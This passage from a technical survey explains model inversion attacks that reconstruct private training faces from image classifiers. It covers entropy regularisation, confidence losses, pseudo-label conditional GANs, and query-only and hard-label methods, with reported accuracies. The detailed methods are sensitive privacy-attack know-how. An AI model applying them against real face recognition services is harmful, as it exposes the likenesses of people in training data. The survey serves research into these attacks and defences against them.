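Wang and Kurz also found that pairs of models whose outputs differed more gave better reconstructions. This may be because networks trained on the same photographs relied on different parts of the face, as heat maps of their face classifiers showed. Combining snapshots of a single model from different points in its training also worked. For a digit classifier, accuracy rose from 90% with one snapshot to 95% with four.

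## Entropy regularisation and the push towards confident predictions

KED-MI's generator loss has a second term besides feature matching. It penalises an image when the predicted probabilities are spread over many people, so training moves G towards images that clearly resemble one private person or another. The penalty is the entropy of the prediction. For a soft label p = (p_1, …, p_K),

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k · log p_k

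Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The stranger's photograph from the earlier example, with the soft label (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05), has an entropy of 0.33 + 0.36 + 0.23 + 0.15 = 1.07 nats. A more confident prediction, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), has an entropy of 0.17. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal, which gives log 4, or about 1.39, for four people and about 6.91 for 1,000. It is zero when the classifier is completely confident in one person, regardless of the number of people.

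### Reversing a method from semi-supervised learning

Chen and colleagues took the idea from a 2005 paper by Grandvalet and Bengio, *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, which adds the entropy of a classifier's predictions on unlabelled examples to its loss. Examples close to a class boundary get uncertain predictions, so the added term favours boundaries that run through regions with few examples. Grandvalet and Bengio train the classifier on fixed examples, whereas KED-MI keeps the classifier fixed and trains G to move its images away from the boundaries.

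Chen and colleagues reason that a network is usually confident about the images it was trained on. T should therefore give private photographs low-entropy soft labels, and generated images that also get confident predictions should be more like the private photographs.

Entropy regularisation may not conflict with feature matching, which trains G to reproduce only the average features of public photographs. For example, with two private people, every face in a public collection might get the label (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69. G could produce faces of which half get (0.97, 0.03) and half get (0.03, 0.97). The average prediction would still be (0.5, 0.5), but each individual prediction would have an entropy of only 0.13. If the averaged features behave roughly like these probabilities, G can lower the entropy of individual images without raising the feature-matching loss.

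### Which network makes the predictions

The text of the KED-MI paper is ambiguous about whose entropy the attacker minimises. The method section says that generated images should have low entropy under the target network. The discussion of the ablation, however, reasons from the discriminator. The formula in the 2020 draft settles the matter:

L_entropy = −Σ_k p_D(k | G(z)) · log p_D(k | G(z))

Here p_D is the output of D, and T does not appear.

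The ablation discussion makes sense only if the entropy term uses the entropy of the discriminator D, not that of the target classifier T. Chen and colleagues argue that the term can't help a discriminator that only separates real images from generated ones, because such a discriminator gives no probabilities for the private people. T returns a probability for each person whatever the design of D, so if the term used T's entropy, an attacker could have added it to GMI as well.

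Training G with D requires no gradients through T, so the attacker needs only T's soft labels on public images for the whole first stage of KED-MI. However, the supervised loss trains D to match T on public photographs but not on G's images. D's prediction for a generated image can therefore have low entropy even when T's soft label for that image has high entropy.

The formula can also give a misleadingly low entropy, because D has K + 1 outputs and the sum covers only the first K. If D gives "generated" a probability of 0.96 and each of four people 0.01, the sum is 0.18, although the probabilities are spread evenly across the four people. Dividing the four values by their total first, as in the earlier example, gives the correct entropy of 1.39. Without that step, G could lower the penalty by producing images that are obviously fake.

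### What the term adds on VGG16

Chen and colleagues measured the term's effect in two versions of the attack, both against a VGG16 trained on CelebA.

| Attack on VGG16 | Attack accuracy without entropy term | With entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, search for one latent vector | 35% | 43% |
| Soft labels and distributional recovery | 62% | 72% |

Entropy regularisation gives a useful gain of 8 to 10 points, though this is the smallest gain from KED-MI's three components. Top-5 attack accuracy rose from 60% to 68% in the first version and from 87% to 92% in the second. The images became only slightly more realistic, with FID falling from 33.8 to 31.1 and from 23.8 to 23.7. These results come from one target model and one split of one dataset, so the size of the gain elsewhere is uncertain.

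### Confidence on images unlike any private photograph

Even if T is confident on nearly all private photographs, the entropy term can also favour images that do not resemble them. The coloured static from the pixel search, for example, had very low entropy.

Using a generator avoids images that look like static, but a classifier can still give a high score to an image that doesn't resemble the target. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) show three generated images that a face recogniser assigns to the same person with scores close to 1.0, though none has that person's characteristic features. When they randomly cropped and resized the images, the average scores fell to nearly zero.

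Their attack uses this fragility to filter candidates. It searches with StyleGAN2, a ready-made face generator trained without a target model and therefore without an entropy term. For each person it produces 200 candidates. T scores nearly all of them close to the maximum, so the plain scores could hardly separate the good candidates from the bad. The attack instead keeps the 50 whose scores stay highest under random transformations. On one face recogniser, this selection raised attack accuracy from 80% to 94%.

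KED-MI in particular seems to produce misleading images. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* tested it on CIFAR-10 with an evaluation classifier that covered all ten classes, and reports an attack accuracy of 50%, compared with 96% in Chen and colleagues' test. Many of the reconstructions got the intended label from the target model but had few features that a person would recognise. When Struppek and colleagues attacked a FaceScrub classifier using public faces from another collection, KED-MI scored only 6%, below GMI's 13%. They suspect that tying the GAN so closely to one target model favours misleading images when public and private data differ.

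Neither result isolates the effect of the entropy term. The CIFAR-10 paper attributes the poor result to feature matching and the use of a single Gaussian for classes with very varied images. The reversal between KED-MI and GMI also does not always occur. In *MIBench*, a benchmark of inversion attacks and defences, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured 17% for KED-MI and 5% for GMI on a CelebA classifier, again with public faces from another collection.

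### Keeping all the classes in play

Entropy also does not depend on which class gets the high probability. The predictions (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) both have an entropy of 0.17. A generator could therefore get a low penalty by producing only faces that the classifier confidently labels as person 1, which would be useless for attacking persons 2 to 4.

An objective can prevent this by also considering the average prediction over many generated images. If the images cover the people evenly, the average is spread out and has high entropy. The difference

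H(average prediction) − average of H(individual predictions)

is the mutual information between image and predicted class, meaning how much one learns about the class from seeing the image. It is large only when the individual predictions are confident and the classes are balanced.

| What the generator produces | Average entropy of an image | Entropy of the average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
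| Confident faces, equally often of each of four people | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Confident faces of person 1 only | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Faces with four equal probabilities | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

KED-MI's term uses only the first column of numbers, so it can't distinguish the first generator from the second. Feature matching provides some balance instead, because a generator that produced only one kind of face would have different average features from the public photographs. But this balance depends on the public collection. If few strangers in it resemble person 4, feature matching does little to push G towards producing faces like person 4's.

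Another way to balance the classes is to choose the class before generating the image. InfoGAN, a GAN design from 2016, gives the generator extra control variables and maximises the mutual information between them and the generated image, as Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Develop an Information Maximizing Generative Adversarial Network InfoGAN in Keras* explains. If one of these variables represents the class and the trainer samples it uniformly, every class gets an equal share of the images. The pseudo-label attack similarly gives G a person's label as an input and adds a loss for images that T does not assign to that person. Unlike the entropy term, this loss specifies the class and uses T, so training G requires gradients through T.

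Some distortion can remain even when the classes are balanced. AC-GAN, another design in which a classifier helps to train the generator, tends to avoid images near the boundaries between classes. *Unbiased Auxiliary Classifier GANs with MINE* describes earlier work that traced this bias to a missing negative conditional entropy term. Since the generator minimises its loss, the missing term would have rewarded less certain predictions. KED-MI's entropy term rewards more certain ones, which strengthens the bias. This is a problem for someone who wants an accurate copy of the training distribution. But an attacker wants to move away from the public distribution, and the bias helps if the private photographs lie away from the boundaries.

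### Why the search slows down as confidence rises

The attacker also maximises confidence in the second stage, when searching for a latent vector for person k. The class is fixed here, so the search can't succeed by producing an image of someone else. But the usual identity loss, −log T_k(x), has a different weakness, which is visible in its gradient.

T first computes a raw score, or logit, o_j for each person j, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

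p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_i exp(o_i)

Taking the negative logarithm for the intended person gives

L_id = −o_k + log Σ_i exp(o_i)

The first part has a derivative of −1 with respect to o_k and zero with respect to the other scores. The derivative of the second part with respect to any score o_j is exp(o_j) / Σ_i exp(o_i), which is p_j again. The whole gradient is therefore

∂L_id/∂o = p − y

where y is 1 for person k and 0 for everyone else.

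Suppose the attacker is targeting person 1 and the classifier gives the current image probabilities of (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05). The gradient is then (−0.45, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05), so descent raises the first score and lowers the others. Once the prediction reaches (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the gradient is (−0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), whose first entry is 15 times smaller. At a probability of 0.999, that entry is 450 times smaller than at the start. The attacker gets the gradient for z by multiplying p − y by the rates at which the scores change with z, so the adjustments to the face shrink too.

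This is a problem because T often gives high probabilities to faces that still look like the random starting point, so a probability of 0.97 does not mean that the reconstruction is nearly finished. Struppek and colleagues compared losses on ten target classes and found that the cross-entropy gradient faded quickly and that most of the visible changes came early, while the scores were still low. In one example, the final face had a high score but kept most of the features of a poorly chosen starting face.

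The gradient's size is only part of the explanation. According to the survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), white-box attackers mainly use gradient descent with momentum or the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so it can partly compensate when the gradient shrinks slowly. It compensates less well for a sudden drop, because the measure still includes the earlier, larger gradients. As the identity loss's gradient shrinks, any other loss in the search also gains relative influence, such as the prior loss in GMI.

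### Losses that keep working at high confidence

The max-margin loss, which the pseudo-label attack uses, avoids probabilities altogether:

L_MM = −o_k + max over j ≠ k of o_j

The max-margin loss is the highest score among the other people minus the score of the intended person, k. Its gradient with respect to the scores is −1 for person k, +1 for the closest rival and 0 for everyone else, whether T's probability for person k is 0.55 or 0.97. The loss also has no lower limit, so the search can keep widening the gap after T is confident. Researchers had earlier used this loss to make stronger adversarial examples, so the search could produce them too. The pseudo-label attack guards against this by requiring several randomly transformed copies of each image to score well.

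*Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) modifies this loss to compare person k with several of the closest rivals instead of one, so that it uses more of the information in T's output.

The logit-based loss that Nguyen and colleagues introduced raises person k's score directly. If h is the list of features before T's last layer and w_k the last layer's weights for person k, then o_k is the product h · w_k (with the bias included), and the loss is

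L_logit = −h · w_k + λ‖h − h_pub‖²

The first part has a constant gradient of −1 with respect to the intended person's score and does not depend on the other scores. The second part penalises inflating the features and keeps h close to h_pub, a typical set of features that the attacker estimates from public images.

Struppek and colleagues instead use the Poincaré loss, which comes from hyperbolic geometry. It treats T's output and the desired output as two points in a ball in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. The first point, u, is the list of raw scores divided by the sum of their absolute values. The second, v, has 0.9999 for person k and 0 for everyone else, because a value of exactly 1 would be infinitely far away. The loss is

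L_P = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

where arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine.

Much of the benefit probably comes from how u is defined. Suppose the raw scores are (4, 2, 1, 1). The probability for person 1 is 0.81, and that person's share in u is 4/8, or 0.50. If the first score rises to 10, the probability is above 0.999, but the share is only 10/14, or 0.71. The cross-entropy loss falls from 0.21 to less than 0.001, so it can barely fall any further. The Poincaré loss falls only from 9.26 to 8.49. Doubling every score would leave u unchanged, so the search can't lower the Poincaré loss by scaling up all the scores, although it can lower the max-margin loss that way.

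### Measured effects of changing the loss

In Struppek and colleagues' ablation on a FaceScrub classifier, attack accuracy was 94% with the Poincaré loss and 76% with cross-entropy. The pseudo-label paper also found a clear improvement over cross-entropy, but max-margin performed best of the three losses, especially when public and private faces differed more. In its test on 100 CelebA identities, the raw score for the intended person kept rising with max-margin after it had levelled off with the other two.

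Qiu and colleagues compared all four losses within the Plug & Play attack, against a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. They repeated the comparison with three distilled copies of T added, which Nguyen and colleagues had proposed to counter overfitting to one network. Their logit-based loss appears to be just −o_k, without the penalty on the features.

| Loss | Gradient on the raw scores | Attack accuracy, T alone | With three distilled copies |
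|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Fades as T_k nears 1 | 76.9% | 94.6% |
| Max-margin | Constant | 81.2% | 91.8% |
| Logit-based | Constant | 88.6% | 94.5% |
| Poincaré | Persists at high confidence | 91.3% | 90.1% |

With T alone, each alternative beats cross-entropy. Max-margin and the logit-based loss both have a constant gradient, but their results differ by seven points, so a constant gradient can't be all that matters. The Poincaré loss beats max-margin by ten points here, whereas the pseudo-label paper ranks them in the opposite order. The two comparisons used different generators and target models, so there may be no single best loss.

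In the last column, cross-entropy gains 18 points from the distilled copies and matches the logit-based loss, while Poincaré drops slightly and comes last. Qiu and colleagues call the logit-based loss the best choice in this setting, but its attack accuracy is no better than cross-entropy's. Its main advantage is a smaller feature distance on a separate face recogniser (0.764 against 0.785).

The copies may address two problems. An image that exploits a quirk of T is less likely to score highly on all four networks. And because the attacker averages the losses, the gradient persists as long as any one network is not yet confident in the target class. The weak result for cross-entropy alone therefore does not show how much of the damage comes from fading gradients and how much from relying on a single network's confidence.

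Pushing T's scores harder can also have side effects. When Nguyen and colleagues used their logit-based loss in KED-MI against the CelebA ResNet-152, attack accuracy rose and the reconstructions were closer in feature distance to the private photographs, but FID worsened from 28 to 39. On handwritten digits, the same loss slightly raised GMI's attack accuracy, but the distance to the nearest private image grew from 127 to 162.

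## Sorting public images into the target model's classes

KED-MI uses one generator for all the private people, with no input that selects one of them. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan et al., AAAI 2023) adds such an input. Its attack, PLG-MI, first sorts public photographs into the target model's classes, then trains a generator that takes a class as well as a latent vector, so the attacker can request images of person 412 from the start. Like GMI and KED-MI, PLG-MI assumes white-box access.

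Yuan and colleagues raise two main objections to KED-MI's generator. First, its latent space is "class-coupled", meaning that the latent vectors for all 1,000 people are mixed together. A search for one person has to pass through regions that produce the others, which they argue confuses different people's features. Second, class information reaches G only indirectly, through the features D learns, so G's loss does not penalise a face for resembling the wrong person.

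According to an appendix, KED-MI borrowed its GAN from semi-supervised learning, where the generator serves only to help train a good classifier. Feature matching suits that aim but tends to make the generated images worse. An attacker needs a good generator because it produces the reconstructions.

### Top-n selection

The sorting method is called top-n selection. The attacker runs every public image through T. For each private person k, the attacker then ranks the images by T_k(x) and gives the top n the pseudo-label k. In the main experiments n is 30, which makes 30,000 labelled images for 1,000 people.

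Suppose the public data consist of six photographs, A to F, and n is 2. For each photograph, the table gives the probabilities T assigns to two of the 1,000 private people. The rest of the probability goes to the other 998.

| Photograph | T_1(x) | T_2(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Person 1 gets photographs A and B, and person 2 gets B and E, so B appears twice in the labelled set. Person 2's matches have probabilities of only 0.09 and 0.04, but they are the best available. C is left out, although its probability of 0.30 for person 1 is more than three times person 2's highest.

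Top-n selection gives every person exactly n images, even if few people in the public data look like them. Sorting by hard label could leave some people with hardly any images, as Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*. The drawback of equal numbers is that some labels mean very little. Li and colleagues, who reuse top-n selection in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, warn that pseudo-labels may be inaccurate when public and private data differ a lot.

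Yuan and colleagues expect the selected photographs to share some distinguishing features with the private person. If person k is a young white man with blond hair, most of the images with pseudo-label k should also show white people with blond hair. A generator trained on those images then has fewer irrelevant skin tones and hair colours to produce. In their examples, the top-ranked photographs usually match the private person in sex, hair colour and skin tone, but plainly show different people. The rest of the likeness has to come from the generator's training and the later search.

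The ranking also depends on which of T's outputs the attacker sorts by. Yuan and colleagues describe sorting by confidence, whereas Li and colleagues sort by the raw scores that T computes before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a two-class model assigns one photograph raw scores of 10 for person 1 and 12 for person 2, and assigns another photograph 5 and 1. The first photograph has the higher raw score for person 1, but its probability for person 1 is only 0.12, against 0.98 for the second. An attacker who has only soft labels can't rank images by raw score, because adding the same number to all of an image's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged.

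### What pseudo-labels keep and discard

KED-MI keeps the whole soft label of every public image, which contains T's scores for many people on that image. Top-n selection instead compares T's scores for one person across many images.

A pseudo-label records only that an image was among the best n for that person. In the example, photograph B's label for person 2 counts as much in training as A's label for person 1, though their probabilities are 0.09 and 0.62. An image's second and third most likely people are also lost, unless the image is among the best n for them too. Images outside every person's best n are not used, whereas KED-MI uses the soft label of every public image.

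In exchange, the attacker gets a separate set of images for each person, which soft labels don't provide and a generator needs to learn one class at a time. Pseudo-labels are also easy to use in other designs. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* lists later attacks that use them to train generators, discriminators and substitutes for the target model. Li and colleagues also average T's internal features over the images selected for person k and use the result as a reference point for that person in their search.

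### Training a generator for each class

A conditional GAN gives both networks a label. The generator G(z, k) turns a latent vector z and a class k into an image. The discriminator D(x, k) scores an image x and a class k as a pair, so a realistic face with the wrong label should get a low score. PLG-MI's networks follow the design in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, by Miyato and Koyama (2018), in which D adds a score for the image's realism to a score for how well its features match a learned vector for class k.

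D's loss is

L_D = E[max(0, 1 − D(x, k))] + E[max(0, 1 + D(G(z, k), k))]

The first average is over public images x with their pseudo-labels k, and the second is over generated images. A real pair that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, but one that scores 1 or more adds nothing. A generated pair adds nothing if it scores −1 or less. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that D doesn't yet separate clearly.

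The generator's loss has two parts:

L_G = −E[D(G(z, k), k)] + α · E[L_MM(T(A(G(z, k))), k)]

The first part is low when D accepts the image as a real photograph with pseudo-label k. The second is a direct penalty from the target model, with weight α. A is a random transformation such as a crop, a rotation or a change of colour. L_MM is the max-margin loss, which is the highest raw score among the other people minus the score for person k. Suppose the attacker uses G to generate an image of person 1, and T gives the image raw scores of (6, 8, 1, 0). The loss is 8 − 6 = 2. If training changes the image so that the scores become (9, 5, 1, 0), the loss falls to −4.

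This penalty compares the generated face with the person requested, a check that Yuan and colleagues found missing in KED-MI. It also limits the harm from poor pseudo-labels. In the example, person 2 has only two weak matches, and a generator that copied them would produce faces that T scores poorly for person 2. The penalty moves those faces towards features that raise T's score for person 2, even if no public photograph shows them.

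### Searching within one class

The second stage looks for a good latent vector for the chosen person k, with G and T fixed:

min over z of Σ_i L_MM(T(A_i(G(z, k))), k)

The sum runs over several randomly transformed copies of the same image, as a guard against adversarial examples.

The latent vector z comes from the same Gaussian for everyone, and the label selects which set of images the conditional generator draws from. Yuan and colleagues loosely describe this as dividing the latent space into one region per class, so that the search covers only the region for person k. The search starts from a face that training has already adapted to person k, whereas in KED-MI it starts from an arbitrary face.

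The search optimises single latent vectors, as in GMI, rather than KED-MI's Gaussian for each person. It also drops the prior loss, so no term in the formula rewards realism. Li and colleagues followed the latent vectors during a PLG-MI search and saw them cluster together and drift away from the Gaussian on which G was trained, while the faces became visibly worse. The random transformations don't prevent this, because T can still recognise a deteriorating face however it is transformed.

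### Results on CelebA

Yuan and colleagues repeated the usual CelebA test, and Li and colleagues later ran the attacks again.

| Attack accuracy | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI, rerun by Yuan and colleagues | 21% | 31% | 29% |
| KED-MI, as published by Chen and colleagues | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| KED-MI, rerun by Yuan and colleagues | 63% | 74% | 74% |
| KED-MI, rerun by Li and colleagues | 63% | 69% | 75% |
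| PLG-MI, as published | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| PLG-MI, rerun by Li and colleagues | 97% | 100% | 100% |

PLG-MI scores 25 to 34 points higher than the rerun of KED-MI and 18 to 25 points higher than the figures Chen and colleagues published. The feature distance from its reconstructions to the nearest private photograph is also 16% to 22% shorter than the rerun's. With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer distinguish among strong attacks, and Yuan and colleagues call it too easy. They ran most of their other face experiments with public data from a different collection.

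Top-n selection's results probably don't come from having more photographs to choose from. Chen and colleagues drew 30,000 public images at random, while the part of CelebA without the private people holds about 170,000. But Li and colleagues also drew 30,000 at random and report using the same set-up for every attack, and PLG-MI did just as well.

The evidence that PLG-MI's images are more realistic is weaker. Against VGG16, Yuan and colleagues report an FID of 18.6 for PLG-MI and 30.9 for KED-MI, but in Li and colleagues' rerun PLG-MI was slightly worse, at 33.3 against 30.5. In Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, PLG-MI had the highest attack accuracy of the white-box attacks on 224×224-pixel images, at 93%, but its FID was 118. The Plug & Play attack, which uses a much more powerful generator, reached 91% with an FID of 46. Researchers still use PLG-MI as a baseline for small images, for example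 in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025).

Outside face recognition, the results are mixed. Yuan and colleagues report that PLG-MI scored 60% on handwritten digits, where KED-MI scored 29% and failed to produce a convincing 3, and 76% on CIFAR-10, where KED-MI scored 50%. Li and colleagues found a similar lead for PLG-MI on photographs of birds, 71% to 46%. Their results conflict on chest X-rays. With healthy X-rays as public data and diseased ones as private data, Yuan and colleagues measured 82% for PLG-MI and 71% for KED-MI, while Li and colleagues measured 37% for PLG-MI and 53% for KED-MI in a very similar test. Li and colleagues say that attacks based on GANs need careful tuning for each new dataset, which may explain the reversal.

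### Training with one model and attacking another

Training a new generator for every target model takes time, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether a generator trained with one model could be used to attack another. All three models classified the same 1,000 people from CelebA. The public photographs came from FaceScrub, which makes the attack harder.

| Model used to train the generator | Attack on VGG16 | Attack on face.evoLVe | Attack on ResNet-152 |
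|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55% | 76% | 81% |
| face.evoLVe | 54% | 57% | 71% |
| ResNet-152 | 57% | 68% | 68% |

KED-MI scored between 5% and 15% in the same nine combinations. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their generator captures general knowledge about the private people, whatever the architecture.

More surprisingly, the generator trained with the model under attack is never the best. For the attack on ResNet-152, a generator trained with VGG16 scored 13 points higher than one trained with ResNet-152. This is probably because the attacker is now using two models. Training with VGG16 doesn't weed out faces that exploit a quirk of that model, but the search then tests them on ResNet-152, which probably doesn't share the quirk. Chen and colleagues, and Wang and Kurz, had already found that attacks improve when the attacker has several models trained on the same people.

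The pseudo-labels refer to these 1,000 people, so attacking a model trained on other people would require sorting the public images again and training a new generator. The test therefore doesn't show that one generator works for any face recogniser.

### How much the pseudo-labels contribute

PLG-MI differs from KED-MI in the labels, the conditional generator, the GAN's losses, the direct penalty from T, the search loss and the random transformations, so its lead can't be credited to the pseudo-labels alone. None of Yuan and colleagues' experiments removes only the labels, but their ablations, all against VGG16, separate some of the other parts. They found that the max-margin loss helped and that transforming the images during the search greatly improved both attack accuracy and realism, though using more than two copies added little. The penalty from T worked best at an intermediate weight.

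The search loss and the transformations don't depend on pseudo-labels, so an attacker could add them to KED-MI. With the logit-based loss from Nguyen and colleagues, KED-MI came within 6 to 8 points of PLG-MI on the CelebA test. A better search therefore seems to explain most of PLG-MI's advantage when public and private photographs come from the same collection.

Qiu and colleagues attacked a FaceScrub classifier using public faces from another collection. They measured attack accuracies of 40% for KED-MI, 71% for KED-MI with Nguyen and colleagues' loss and distilled copies of the classifier, and 99.8% for PLG-MI. Those two changes to the search close about half of the gap between KED-MI and PLG-MI. The other half probably comes largely from PLG-MI's generator, which combines the pseudo-labels with a penalty from the target classifier.

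Li and colleagues' ablation helps separate those two. They replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, and trained it on public photographs with top-n pseudo-labels. Against VGG16, attack accuracy was 76% with the labels alone and 93% after further training with a penalty from T, with the same search in both cases. The penalty also made the images slightly less realistic (FID rose from 21 to 24). The 76% accuracy suggests that pseudo-labels can support a strong attack without the penalty, but T also guided the search, and the ablation had no run without labels for comparison.

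Yuan and colleagues also found that varying n, the number of images per person, from 10 to 40 made no significant difference. The strangers ranked 11th to 40th for a person may share the same broad features as the first ten, in which case the labels matter but a few good examples are enough. Alternatively, the penalty from T may be strong enough to correct for almost any choice of labels. The range they tested is too narrow to distinguish these explanations, since 40 images are a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands available. Training the generator on randomly shuffled pseudo-labels would be a more direct test.

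## Attacks by someone who can only query the target model

GMI, KED-MI and PLG-MI need the target model's parameters, because their searches follow gradients through T. A company can withhold the parameters by keeping T on its own servers and answering queries over the internet. The attacker can still collect soft labels for public images, but cannot calculate which change to z would raise T_k(G(z)).

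An attacker can estimate the gradient from queries, as Fredrikson and colleagues did in 2015, but each step takes about two queries for every number being optimized. For an image with 12,288 pixel values, that is about 24,600 queries per step. Searching over a latent vector of 512 numbers reduces this to about 1,000, but a search usually takes hundreds of steps for each person. Later attacks make more use of T's outputs on public or generated faces. Some train a network to turn predictions back into pictures, or train a copy of T whose gradients the attacker can compute. Others search without gradients.

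### Training a network to run the target model backwards

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, trained an inverse network, which takes a soft label as input and outputs an image. The attacker makes the training examples by sending each public photograph x to T and storing the soft label T(x) with it. The inverse network V then learns to reproduce x from T(x) by minimising

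L_inv = E_x ‖V(trunc_m(T(x))) − x‖²

This is the squared difference between the pixels of a public photograph and those of its reconstruction, averaged over the public data.

The function trunc_m keeps the m largest probabilities and sets the rest to zero. With m = 2, the soft label (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05) becomes (0.55, 0.30, 0, 0). Yang and colleagues added this step because services often return only the five or ten most likely classes. A network trained on complete soft labels is not trained on inputs that are mostly zeros, and they found that it produces meaningless output for them. Truncating the training inputs with m set to the number of classes the service returns removes the mismatch.

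They also found that V worked better with the logarithms of the probabilities. The probabilities 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009, but their natural logarithms differ by 2.3. Taking logarithms recovers T's raw scores except for an unknown constant, which training also estimates.

Once V is trained, each reconstruction takes one pass through V and no more queries to T. If the attacker has the soft label of another user's photograph, V can reconstruct that photograph. To get a picture of private person k instead, the attacker trains V with m = 1, so that each input contains only the top-ranked person's probability, and then enters a one-hot vector with 1 for person k and 0 for everyone else. T would give this label to a photograph that it assigned to person k with complete confidence.

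In the main test, T recognised 530 people from FaceScrub, and the public data were about 196,000 CelebA photographs of other people. Yang and colleagues compared reconstructions from the m highest probabilities, with m set to 10, 50, 100 and 530. When V was trained without truncation, it produced recognisable faces only if m was very large. Training with truncation made the faces recognisable at every m, though more generic at the lower values. For example, the reconstruction of a face photographed from the side faced forwards when m was 10 or 50, and turned to the side when m was 100.

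These results are pictures without accuracy scores, so they don't measure how much each extra probability improves the reconstruction. The paper gives reconstruction errors for a different test, in which V was trained on the classifier's own training photographs. The average error on unseen photographs was 0.107, and adding public CelebA faces to the training set reduced it to 0.008, so V seems to overfit when it has too few training faces.

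The loss limits how specific the pictures can be. If several public photographs have the same truncated label, V has to return one image for all of them, and the image with the lowest squared error is their pixel-by-pixel average. For example, if a pixel is 0.2 in one photograph and 0.8 in another, returning 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.09, while returning 0.2 gives 0.18. With m = 1, many photographs share nearly the same label, so V's picture of person k should be close to an average of the strangers whom T mistakes for person k. This probably explains why all the one-hot pictures faced forwards, although the private photographs had many poses.

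Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, later measured the one-hot method's attack accuracy at 1.7% on CelebA with 1,000 private people, 2% on PubFig83 with 50, and 0.5% on FaceScrub with 200. The last two figures match random guessing. Kahla and colleagues suggest that a GAN captures more from public images than an inverse network does. However, they describe an inverse network trained on soft labels and then given one-hot inputs. If they left out the truncation, their test recreated the mismatch that truncation is meant to remove.

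Some attacks still use inverse networks to reconstruct particular inputs. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) attacked face-login systems, which store a list of features for each user instead of a photograph. They trained an inverse network on public faces and the systems' outputs for them, then applied it to leaked features. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against existing cryptographic schemes meant to protect those features.

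### Searching with hard labels alone

Kahla and colleagues also introduced boundary-repelling model inversion (BREP-MI), the first search that needs only hard labels. They assume that a typical image of person k lies in the region of latent space where T's hard label is k, far from the boundary with other people. The attacker trains an ordinary GAN on public faces and draws latent vectors until T labels one of the generated faces as person k.

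The attacker then queries T on N points at a distance r from the current z, and calculates

g = (1/N) Σ_n Φ(z + r · u_n) · u_n

Each u_n is a random unit vector. Φ is 0 if T labels the face generated from that point as person k, and −1 otherwise. Adding a multiple of g to z moves z away from the points with the wrong label. In two dimensions, if the points north, south and west of z have the right label and the point to the east does not, then g = ¼ · (−1) · (1, 0) = (−0.25, 0), and z moves west. When all N points have the right label, the attacker increases r and repeats the process until they can't find a larger sphere on which all N points have the right label.

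Kahla and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier the direction of g approaches that of the true gradient as r grows. A deep network has curved boundaries, so increasing r stops helping once r is too large. Against a face.evoLVe model trained on CelebA, attack accuracy was 23% at the smallest radius, even though T had given the right hard label to every face the attack produced at that radius. Accuracy rose to 80% at about six times that radius and fell at larger radii.

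The finished BREP-MI attack scored 76%, compared with 82% for KED-MI and 32% for GMI, both of which used the model's parameters. BREP-MI probably beat GMI because, like KED-MI, it searches for a whole neighbourhood of good faces. On FaceScrub, BREP-MI scored 36% and KED-MI scored 48%.

### Copying the target model and attacking the copy

An attacker who can't get gradients from T can train a substitute model S to match T's outputs, then run a white-box attack on S. The simplest way is to label public images with T and train S on them. In their label-only paper, Nguyen and colleagues tried this with hard labels and attacked S with KED-MI. Attack accuracy was only 6%, partly because hard labels assign hardly any public faces to some people. It rose to 10% after they made the classes more balanced.

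Their own attack, LOKT (label-only via knowledge transfer), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2023, labels generated faces instead. It uses a conditional generator G(z, k), like PLG-MI's, and a discriminator with two outputs. One, D(x), is the probability that an image is real. The other is a classifier C, where C_k(x) is the probability that the image shows person k. Let h be T's hard label for the generated face G(z, k). The two losses are

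L_D,C = −E[log D(x)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z, k)))] − E[log C_h(G(z, k))]

L_G = E[log(1 − D(G(z, k)))] − E[log C_k(G(z, k))]

The first loss trains D and C together, and the second trains G. The public photographs x serve only as D's examples of real faces, so they need no labels.

The method depends on the difference between h and k. Suppose the attacker requests person 3 and T labels the generated face as person 7. The attacker trains C with the label 7, because C is meant to copy T. But G's loss uses the label 3, so training changes G until C assigns the faces generated for person 3 to that person. The attacker can't get gradients from T but can compute them from C. T's labels almost never matched the requests at the start of training, but they matched more often as training went on. The attacker can also request every person equally often, which reduces the effect of the imbalance in the public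 photographs.

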